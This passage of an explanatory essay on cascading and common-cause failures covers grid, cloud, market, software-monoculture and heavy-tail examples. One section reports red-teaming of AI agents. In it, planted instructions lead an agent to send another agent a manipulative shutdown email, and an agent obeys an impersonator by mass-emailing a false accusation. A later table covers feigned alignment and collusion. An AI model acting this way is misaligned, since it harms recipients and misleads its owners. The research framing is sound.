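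In Spain, dependence between networks appeared mainly during the recovery. Voice communications failed at some generators and local distribution companies, which slowed the restart. Operators tried to restart several regions independently, but these attempts failed and they had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Power from France and Morocco also helped. Portugal had its grid back soon after midnight, and Spain by about 4 a.m. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, partly because the lines to France disconnected, which completed the isolation of Spain and Portugal.

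The blackout also complicates the case against automation, because the cascade was too fast for people to respond to and one of the panel's remedies is to automate the shunt reactors. The blackout was at least partly foreseeable. EPRI found that Spain had a persistent problem with high voltage, and the panel noted similar root causes in a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. As at Three Mile Island, people had seen much of the danger before, though not this exact sequence of events.

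### The Amazon outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a long outage in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that managed addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS was responsible for the outage, but its account is unusually detailed about its own mistakes.

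One program wrote plans that listed which machines should receive the database's traffic. Three independent copies of a second program applied these plans, so that the service could survive the loss of one or two copies. On the night of the outage, one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main address, the plan was long out of date. Another copy had meanwhile installed the newest plan and begun to delete old ones. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the other copy then deleted that plan because of its age, which left the main address empty.

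The automation could not repair the record, so engineers restored it by hand at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the fault began. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m.

Most of that delay came from the recovery. A program that manages AWS's physical servers has to keep renewing a lease, a kind of temporary registration, with each one. It could not do this without the database, so many leases expired. When the database returned, the program had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out before it finished. Each failed attempt added more work to the queue, which led to what AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually cleared the queues by limiting incoming requests and restarting the program's machines in groups.

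A further backlog caused some new servers to start before their network connections were ready. This made automatic health checks fail even for equipment that was working properly, so the system removed that equipment from service. Customers lost capacity they needed until engineers switched off the automatic removals.

The database fault spread through dependence, much as failures do in Buldyrev's model, although here the dependence mostly ran one way. The overload that followed resembles the one in Motter and Lai's model, except that work piled up over time instead of moving elsewhere. Neither model includes repair, so neither can explain why this outage lasted so long. Fixing the first fault left a backlog that kept the system down. Retries make a chain of steps more reliable when failures are rare, but here everything had failed at once, and they added to the overload.

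The outage stayed largely within one region. Servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their databases elsewhere could use those copies. But separate regions limit a cascade only if nothing essential depends on just one of them. Customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries with certain credentials in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made every region consult a service in Virginia. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was also unusable for hours.

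### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the main American stock indices were already down more than 4 per cent. They then dropped another 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, attributed much of the 2010 flash crash to interacting trading programs. A large investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010).

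This rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant many willing buyers. That afternoon, few investors wanted to buy and hold the contracts. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume without adding lasting demand. If volume doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the rule would raise the program's sales from 900 to 1,800 a minute, however far the price had fallen. The extra sales gave the traders more contracts to resell to one another.

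FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds at the worst point of the crash, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fall spread from futures to shares through arbitrage, the practice of profiting from price differences between markets. Arbitrage traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which normally keeps prices in the two markets in line but this time pushed share prices down too. E-Mini prices began to recover just after a brief automatic halt in trading.

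It is uncertain how much of the crash this loop explains. The 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3 per cent of the day's trading in the E-Mini, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found the official account unconvincing. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton said that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers.

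According to the regulators, the crash, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, happened without any part malfunctioning. The selling program followed its rule, and the traders' programs limited their risk. Because nothing had broken, prices could recover as soon as buyers returned.

### Interacting AI agents

Trading programs follow narrow rules about prices and quantities. An agent built on a language model can act on almost any message, so one agent's mistake can affect other agents in many more ways.

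*Agents of Chaos* reports direct observations of how failures spread. In the two-week experiment, 20 researchers tried to break six agents set up on two chat servers. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run commands on their own virtual machines and edit the files that held their instructions. People started most of the agents' actions, and the functions that let agents act on a schedule often failed.

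To test whether two agents could get stuck in a loop, a researcher who owned neither told both to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. The agents were still exchanging messages at least nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. That is very little computing, but nothing in the instructions would have ended the exchange. Other attempts to create a loop failed. In one, an agent checked its files for changes, found that nothing was happening and stopped.

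A false alarm inspired this test. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been keeping the conversation going by stepping in every few messages. The owner had misread the cause even with only a handful of agents and full records.

Another test came closer to a cascade. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep in memory a link to the document, which the researcher could edit online. The researcher then added "holidays", including one on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email to get it to shut down, and shared the constitution with other agents without being told to. The harmful instruction therefore reached other agents, but the paper does not report that Flux shut down or that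 any other agent followed the document.

In a later test, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list within minutes. Recipients asked the researchers about it or complained of spam. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

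Some attempts to spread harm failed. A researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update with hidden instructions for other agents to leak information and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the instructions and did not publish them. It also ignored similar instructions in an image. The connections that carry bad instructions can also carry warnings. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safer policy.

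The researchers did not estimate failure rates themselves, but they cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which malicious text put agents into endless loops more than 80 per cent of the time. That figure measures how often an attack works on its target, not how often the effect spreads to other agents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures among interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to coordinate, as when two self-driving cars swerve the same way while trying to avoid a crash. Conflict comes from incompatible goals, as when agents for rival firms compete for the same scarce supplies. In collusion, agents cooperate against the interests of others, for example by keeping prices high.

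The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely. Two of them, network effects and destabilising dynamics, directly concern how failures spread. Network effects depend on who passes information to whom, and one of the report's case studies concerns falsehoods and bias moving through networks of AI systems. Small error rates could add up in these networks. For example, if ten agents rewrite a document in turn, each with a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious error, about 40 per cent of the final versions will contain one unless a later agent corrects it. Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops like the one in the flash crash.

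The claim that these mechanisms could spread failures through an economy is still mostly inference. The agents in the experiment controlled email accounts and small virtual machines, and the worst effects were lost files, leaked messages and a false accusation. A cascade through an economy would need many agents that control money, goods or infrastructure and act on one another's output before anyone checks it. In the flash crash, simple programs with such control disrupted a large market within minutes, but language-model agents might not do the same. They may be better at noticing that something is odd, but they also respond to a much wider range of messages.

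The most useful unmeasured number is R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Researchers could estimate it by planting an error in one agent among hundreds and counting how many others act on it, then repeating the test with different models and safeguards. If R is well below 1, most errors will die out even among millions of agents. If R is above 1, an error could spread to a large share of them, and the damage would depend on what those agents had permission to do.

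## When copies fail together

Two AI agents that never act on each other's output cannot pass errors to each other, but they can still fail at the same time if they run on the same model. Cutting the links between parts can halt a cascade, but it would not prevent this kind of common-cause failure, because every part already has the same flaw. On Air France 447, for example, ice crystals apparently blocked more than one pitot probe at about the same time, so the spares gave little protection.

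### The beta-factor model

Engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much protection a spare gives when some failures have a common cause. Let *q* be the probability that a unit fails in a given period, and let β (beta) be the share of its failures that strike every unit together. For two units:

P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

Here β*q* is the chance of a shared failure, and the squared term is the chance that both units fail separately. Suppose *q* is 0.01. If the units were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0001. If a tenth of failures are shared, the probability is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, roughly eleven times as high. The table extends the calculation to more units.

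| Units | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

With shared failures, a second unit makes total failure about nine times less likely. A third lowers the remaining risk by only 7 per cent and a fourth by almost nothing, because the risk can't fall below β*q* however many spares are added. Someone with two units would gain more by halving β, perhaps by buying the units from different makers, than by adding any number of identical spares.

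The model is crude because it assumes that a shared failure disables every unit, when in practice some may keep working. β is also hard to estimate, because shared failures are rare in systems reliable enough to need the calculation.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Identical copies of a program have the same bugs, so for software errors β is close to 1. N-version programming is meant to lower β. Several teams separately write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

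*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program.

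Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision.

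Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did three of his former students. They argued that the programmers had worked casually, that the problem was too small, and that UCLA's more rigorous process had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their programs had also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

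The reply is convincing about independence, but it doesn't settle whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures. Nobody had tested that in a controlled comparison.

Majority voting did reduce failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they did not claim otherwise. Their programs failed 0.07% of the time on average, while majority votes among three failed 0.004% of the time, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the votes would have failed about 0.0001% of the time, nearly 40 times less often still.

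Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents made this mistake.

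Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting could not remove the failures that many programs shared. The students' programs were individually less reliable than the AI programs, failing about 700 times in a million on average, but groups of three students' programs failed only about 40 times. The two experiments used different test inputs, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that better programs do not always make a better group.

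Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test, reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models, mostly small or older, write programs for 224 problems. Votes among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and only 27 per cent when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, so diversity gave the least protection in unusual conditions.

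### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs deep inside Windows, where a crash can take down the whole computer. The company regularly sends it small files with rules for recognising new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike published a root-cause analysis the next month. In February it had introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that supplied data to the rules provided only 20 values. Early rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The July file contained a rule that did check the field, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its data and Windows crashed.

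CrowdStrike had a program that checked new rules before release, but it passed this one because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The safeguard shared a mistake with the thing it was checking, which can produce a high β even between two quite different pieces of software.

The computers crashed because CrowdStrike had sent them all the same file at about the same time, not because the fault spread from one to another. The crashes then set off cascades. For example, cancelled flights left airline crews in the wrong cities.

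CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download a fix. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. Encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

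Recovery was slow but never in much doubt, because the fix was simple and technicians had working equipment. The failure had hit less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers and no Macs or Linux machines. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages. Its customers still share the same software, but a file that crashes computers immediately should now reach only a few customers. Staged releases would give less protection against a flaw that stays hidden until a rare event triggers it everywhere.

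### When everyone uses the same algorithm

A monoculture exists when many users rely on the same system or on near copies of it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used AI model from the simultaneous failure of several models with similar weaknesses. A hospital can avoid the first risk by choosing a less popular model, but this will not help if that model has the same weaknesses as the popular one.

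A shared algorithm can do harm without malfunctioning. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that such an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than each of the methods it replaces.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, two good and one bad. The firm that chooses first is picked at random. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both.

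| Place given to the bad candidate | Each recruiter | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 50% |
| Last | 40% | 45% |

The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter because it is less likely to rank the bad candidate first and more likely to rank them last. If both firms use it, they hire the top two names on the same list, so both get a good candidate only when the bad one is last, which happens 45 per cent of the time. If they use separate recruiters, the firm that chooses first gets a good candidate 80 per cent of the time. The other firm's recruiter then has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the remaining good candidate to the bad one. Both firms therefore hire well 48 per cent of the time, and exactly one does the rest of the time.

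The firms would be better off if both gave up the algorithm, but neither has a reason to do so alone. A firm that switched to its recruiter while its rival kept the algorithm would lower its own chance of a good hire from 72.5 to 71 per cent.

Later research suggests that such losses are often modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms use the algorithm's output strategically instead of simply following its recommendations.

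In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring with real CVs. Firms were worst at hiring the best candidates when they all used one randomly chosen language model. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models made more similar errors than a random selection did. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked more when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

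These studies concern the average quality of decisions. Catastrophic risk depends more on how often many systems make the same serious mistake at once.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

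Shared errors weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model as the judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared failure among AI agents can look exactly like several reviewers confirming a result. It suggests treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign.

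Correlation also limits how much extra copies can add. By a standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A million copies would be equivalent to less than 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy.

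High correlations between models' errors can be misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation would appear even if the models reasoned independently, because they were forecasting the same events. If three forecasters each give an event a 50 per cent chance and it happens, all three have the same error. The errors of excellent human forecasters would also be somewhat correlated for this reason.

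Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg co-wrote the study of 350 models, and Raghavan co-wrote the original work on monoculture. They point out that two unrelated students both tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed.

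But this correction can hide a real monoculture. If every model in a study has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, but similar once they added models from other companies. The larger dataset also contained clusters that seemed to reflect who had built the models, so they concluded that some monoculture is real.

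When several models in a system fail together, the remedy depends on the cause, even if the damage is the same. If the models failed because they had similar training, using a more varied set should help. If the task is hard for every model, more variety won't help, and the system needs a person, a simpler program or some other kind of check.

It is also unclear whether progress makes models more alike. Nogueira and colleagues found that the tests failed by the stronger models' programs overlapped less with those failed by other models' programs. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for multiple-choice answers. The measures differ, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

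### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers often plan to combine several, so that one can work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases. Under the beta-factor model, if only a tenth of the failures are shared, all ten fail together about once in a hundred cases, which is far closer to the figure for perfect correlation than to the one for independence.

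Dung and Mai considered seven techniques. In three, a model learns from feedback from people, another AI system or a weaker supervisor. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

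They then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique. The table counts their answers, leaving out three that they marked as unclear.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | 2 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | 4 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 |
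| Narrow training on something bad causes broad misbehaviour | 4 |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 |

The three feedback techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Combining them may therefore give much less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition on the list that clearly threatens both.

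Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it relies on reasoned judgements rather than an experiment. Some of the judgements are shaky. For example, they mark iterated amplification in their table as free of the risks from deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. More importantly, a condition that could defeat two techniques will not necessarily defeat both at once, so the table cannot provide a value for β. It does show which combinations researchers should test first. If techniques failed together across many deployed systems, the result could resemble what the AI researcher Paul Christiano has called a correlated automation failure.

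### When a shared system is safer

Sharing a system still has real advantages. Its developer can repair a flaw once for everyone, whereas users of 20 different systems may have to wait for 20 repairs. A widely used system also gets more scrutiny, because more people run into its faults and more researchers study it.

Diversity also has drawbacks. According to Shape of Code, writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. AI has made this much cheaper, but someone still has to maintain the versions and build the part that compares their answers, and that part can fail too. Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can even make a system less reliable by adding components. They also thought developers might do better to spend the money on testing or formal verification.

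A shared system can use more than one method. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that one algorithm could combine the information that many separate algorithms would have used, and so match or beat them. This would answer Kleinberg and Raghavan's concern about average quality, but it would not protect against a bad update to the combined algorithm.

The beta-factor model helps to compare these arguments. Suppose that a shared system has a serious failure, which affects everyone, with probability *s*. Suppose also that each of many separate systems has a serious failure with probability *q*, and that a share β of this probability comes from causes common to all of them. The separate systems then all fail together with a probability of about β*q*, so monoculture makes the worst case more likely only if *s* is greater than β*q*.

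To avoid raising the risk that everyone fails at once, the shared system has to be at least ten times as reliable as a typical separate one if β is 0.1, but only twice as reliable if β is 0.5. Evidence that different models already make the same mistakes therefore means that using several models gives less protection than people might hope, but also that moving everyone to one very good model would add less risk than it seems.

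Researchers would need to measure both reliability and β for serious failures, since results on exam questions may be a poor guide to either. They could give models from different companies the same rare emergencies, misleading data and attacks, and record how often all of them take a harmful action. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating such an analysis with several reasonable baselines and a varied set of models. Testing people and simpler programs as well would show whether a different kind of check fails less often on the same cases.

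The size of the worst case depends on how many essential services rely on each model, including indirectly through suppliers. Current rules are a weak guide to this. According to Hacker and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model below that threshold could do more damage than one above it if many hospitals or power companies depended on it.

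Finally, researchers would need to know how long those services could operate without the model and what they would use instead. A hospital may have a contract with a second AI supplier, but if that supplier's product runs on the same model, the hospital could lose both products on the same day.

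## Black swans and heavy tails

Whether an event is a black swan, in Taleb's sense, depends on what the observer expected. A hospital that lost two AI products on the same day because both ran on one model might never have imagined such a failure, while the suppliers might have known for years that it could happen. A heavy tail describes the sizes of events, regardless of what anyone expected. People use both ideas to argue that the worst accident so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible, but the two ideas need different evidence.

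### What makes an event a black swan

Taleb defines "black swan" in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*. A black swan is an event that lies outside normal expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact, and afterwards people come up with explanations that make it look predictable. The name comes from the European belief that all swans were white, which millions of sightings supported until Europeans reached Australia.

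Whether an event meets this definition depends on the observer. Taleb notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) also describes a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days, each adding to its statistical evidence that people care about its welfare. Its slaughter on day 1,001 surprises the turkey but not the farmer.

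It therefore makes little sense to call an accident a black swan without saying whom it surprised. The physicist Didier Sornette and Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters. According to Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, they repeatedly found that organisations had suppressed signs of danger. Because the study started from disasters, it can't show how often similar signs appear without a disaster following. But it does suggest that when a manager calls a disaster unforeseeable, the warnings may simply not have reached that manager.

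Expectations can also change what happens. Taleb argues that if people had taken the risk seriously on 10 September 2001, planes would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the next day's attack would not have happened. Accidents involve no attacker looking for unguarded weaknesses, but engineers fix many of the weaknesses they know about, so those that remain will tend to be ones nobody noticed.

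### Rare events, unknown odds and dragon kings

Many disasters that people call black swans are better described as "grey swans", which are rare but foreseen. A city may know that its river will one day rise higher than anyone alive has seen, and engineers may put the chance at about 1 per cent a year. Such a flood could ruin the city, but it would not be a black swan for the engineers, because they had foreseen it.

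A black swan is a possibility that people haven't thought of, so it also differs from a known possibility with unknown odds. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. Diplomats in 1950, for example, could easily imagine a nuclear war, but they had no sound way to calculate its probability.

Sornette's "dragon king" is an event far larger than even a heavy-tailed distribution would predict, because a special mechanism amplified it. One example in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) is Paris, which is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. Sornette attributes this to centuries of centralised government. Another example is a material under stress, which forms small cracks whose sizes follow a regular pattern and then breaks, releasing many times more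 energy than the largest crack did.

Sornette concludes that large losses during a stock market crash are not independent, because each one helps to cause the next. He estimates that the Nasdaq share index falls 10 per cent in a day about once every four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and happen about once in four million years. Markets have had many crashes of that size in recent decades.

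*Prediction* (2010) presents dragon kings as a direct refutation of the black-swan view. In that view, a great earthquake is a small one that kept growing, so nothing distinguishes it in advance. Sornette thinks dragon kings often give warning because they tend to occur near tipping points. A system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, its parts move together more, and its fluctuations grow. He reports that his group warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices in a paper posted in June 2005, and that it also warned of major falls in Chinese share prices.

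These successes are hard to judge without knowing how many of the group's warnings were false alarms. The signals also vary. Sornette writes that fluctuations grow near a transition, but also that volatility was often stable or falling before the great financial crashes. Even a dragon king that gives warning can still be a black swan for nearly everyone it hits, because a warning helps only those who are looking for it.

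### Would an AI catastrophe be a black swan?

An AI catastrophe in general would not be a black swan to anyone who follows the subject. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists six commonly discussed types: cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, geopolitical risk, and the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers could not reasonably say that nobody had thought of these risks.

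The size of a catastrophe could surprise even people who expected one. Taleb points out that many people predicted the First World War, but nobody predicted its magnitude. Similarly, someone who expects a serious AI accident may have in mind a week-long outage of online banking, and the actual accident could be much worse.

The way an AI catastrophe happens could also be a surprise. Chin observes that people mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI vaguely, without concrete steps leading from current systems to catastrophe. A vague prediction can come true in a way that nobody prepared for, and a forecast that any AI disaster would confirm is of little use to engineers.

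People may also prepare too narrowly for the failures they predict. According to Chin, leading AI companies typically test their models for abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. These priorities are sensible, but they leave other risks less examined. Taleb illustrates this problem with the Maginot Line, which France built along the path of an earlier German invasion and which Hitler's army went around.

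It would be fair to call an AI accident a black swan if no one had described its mechanism beforehand in enough detail to act on. Many accidents would probably fall between black swans and foreseen failures, as the 2026 ground stop did, since it had a precedent in 2009.

### The mathematics of heavy tails

Taleb uses weight as an example of a quantity with a thin tail and wealth as an example of one with a heavy tail. If the heaviest person in the world joins a group of 1,000 people, the group's total weight barely changes, but if Bill Gates joins, its total wealth increases more than 100,000-fold.

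The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a power law. If *m* is the smallest event it covers, the chance that an event is larger than *x* is:

P(X > *x*) = (*x*/*m*)^−α

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly large events become rare, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 1, doubling the size halves the chance. When α is 2, doubling the size divides the chance by four. (Many papers quote a different exponent, equal to α + 1, which describes the probability density.)

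The table compares two power laws with an exponential distribution, in which the chance shrinks by the same factor each time the size grows by a fixed amount. The exponential has a mean of 2*m*, the same as the power law with α = 2.

| Size of event | Power law, α = 1 | Power law, α = 2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times *m* | 10% | 1% | 0.7% |
| More than 100 times *m* | 1% | 0.01% | About 2 in 10²² |
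| More than 1,000 times *m* | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Less than 1 in 10²¹⁷ |

At ten times the minimum, the exponential and the power law with α = 2 give nearly the same probability. At 100 times, the probabilities differ by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁷. An analyst who has seen only small and medium-sized events may therefore have almost no basis for judging whether a huge event is rare or practically impossible.

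When α is 1 or less, the mean of a power law is infinite. If α is 1, for example, half of the events are between *m* and 2*m*, a quarter are between 2*m* and 4*m*, an eighth are between 4*m* and 8*m*, and so on. Each of these bands has half as many events as the one before, but those events are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. There are infinitely many bands, so the total is infinite. If α is above 1, each band adds less than the one before and the mean is finite.

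The variance, which measures how widely sizes are spread, depends on the squares of the sizes, which quadruple from one band to the next. The variance is therefore finite only if the number of events falls by more than a factor of four per band, which requires α to exceed 2.

Any actual set of accidents has a finite average, even if the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that an infinite mean makes this average unstable. It can be small in one set of events and enormous in the next, so it is a poor guide to what to expect.

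### Broken records and calm years

Heavy tails make new records exceed old ones by wider margins, but they don't make records more frequent. If events are independent and come from the same distribution, the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest so far, whatever the shape of the tail. Under a power law with α = 1, an event that breaks the record has a 50 per cent chance of being at least twice as large as the old one. With α = 2, the chance is 25 per cent. Under the exponential in the table, the chance is about 1 in 22,000 if the old record is 20 times *m*.

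Newman also shows that the largest of *n* events grows roughly in proportion to *n*^(1/α). With ten times as many events, the largest will typically be about ten times as large if α is 1, and about three times as large if α is 2. If AI failures have a heavy tail, wider deployment would tend to cause more failures and make the worst one larger, even if each system stayed as safe as before.

Extreme events also have no typical size. Taleb suggests that we should expect a war that kills more than 5 million people to kill about 10 million, and one that kills more than 500 million to kill about a billion. Remaining life expectancy, by contrast, shrinks with age. A woman in a developed country who reaches 79 can expect about ten more years, but one who reaches 90 can expect fewer than five.

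Quiet periods mislead people partly because a short record provides little evidence about rare events, as with the FAA's 68 trouble-free router installations. A friend of Taleb's bought a package of risky mortgage loans on the grounds that 30 years of history showed the trade was safe.

Heavy tails make the problem worse because a few events cause much of the damage. If α is 1.3, the largest 1 per cent of events cause about 35 per cent of the total damage in the long run. A record of 50 events has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them, so the average damage calculated from a record of that length will usually be too low, even if the calculation is correct. Taleb gives an extreme example from finance, a portfolio tied to British interest rates between 1988 and 2008. Close to 99 per cent of its variation came on a single day, when the European Monetary System collapsed.

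### Two sources of heavy tails

The physicist Per Bak and his colleagues proposed that some systems drift by themselves towards a critical point, where a small disturbance can have effects of any size. They called this self-organised criticality. Newman explains it with a simple model of a forest on a grid:

1. Trees appear at random on empty squares.
2. Occasionally lightning strikes a random square. If it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it.
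3. While trees are sparse, fires stay small and the forest keeps filling up.
4. Once trees cover enough of the grid, most of them join into one huge cluster, and the next strike there burns it all.
5. The forest thins out and begins to fill again.

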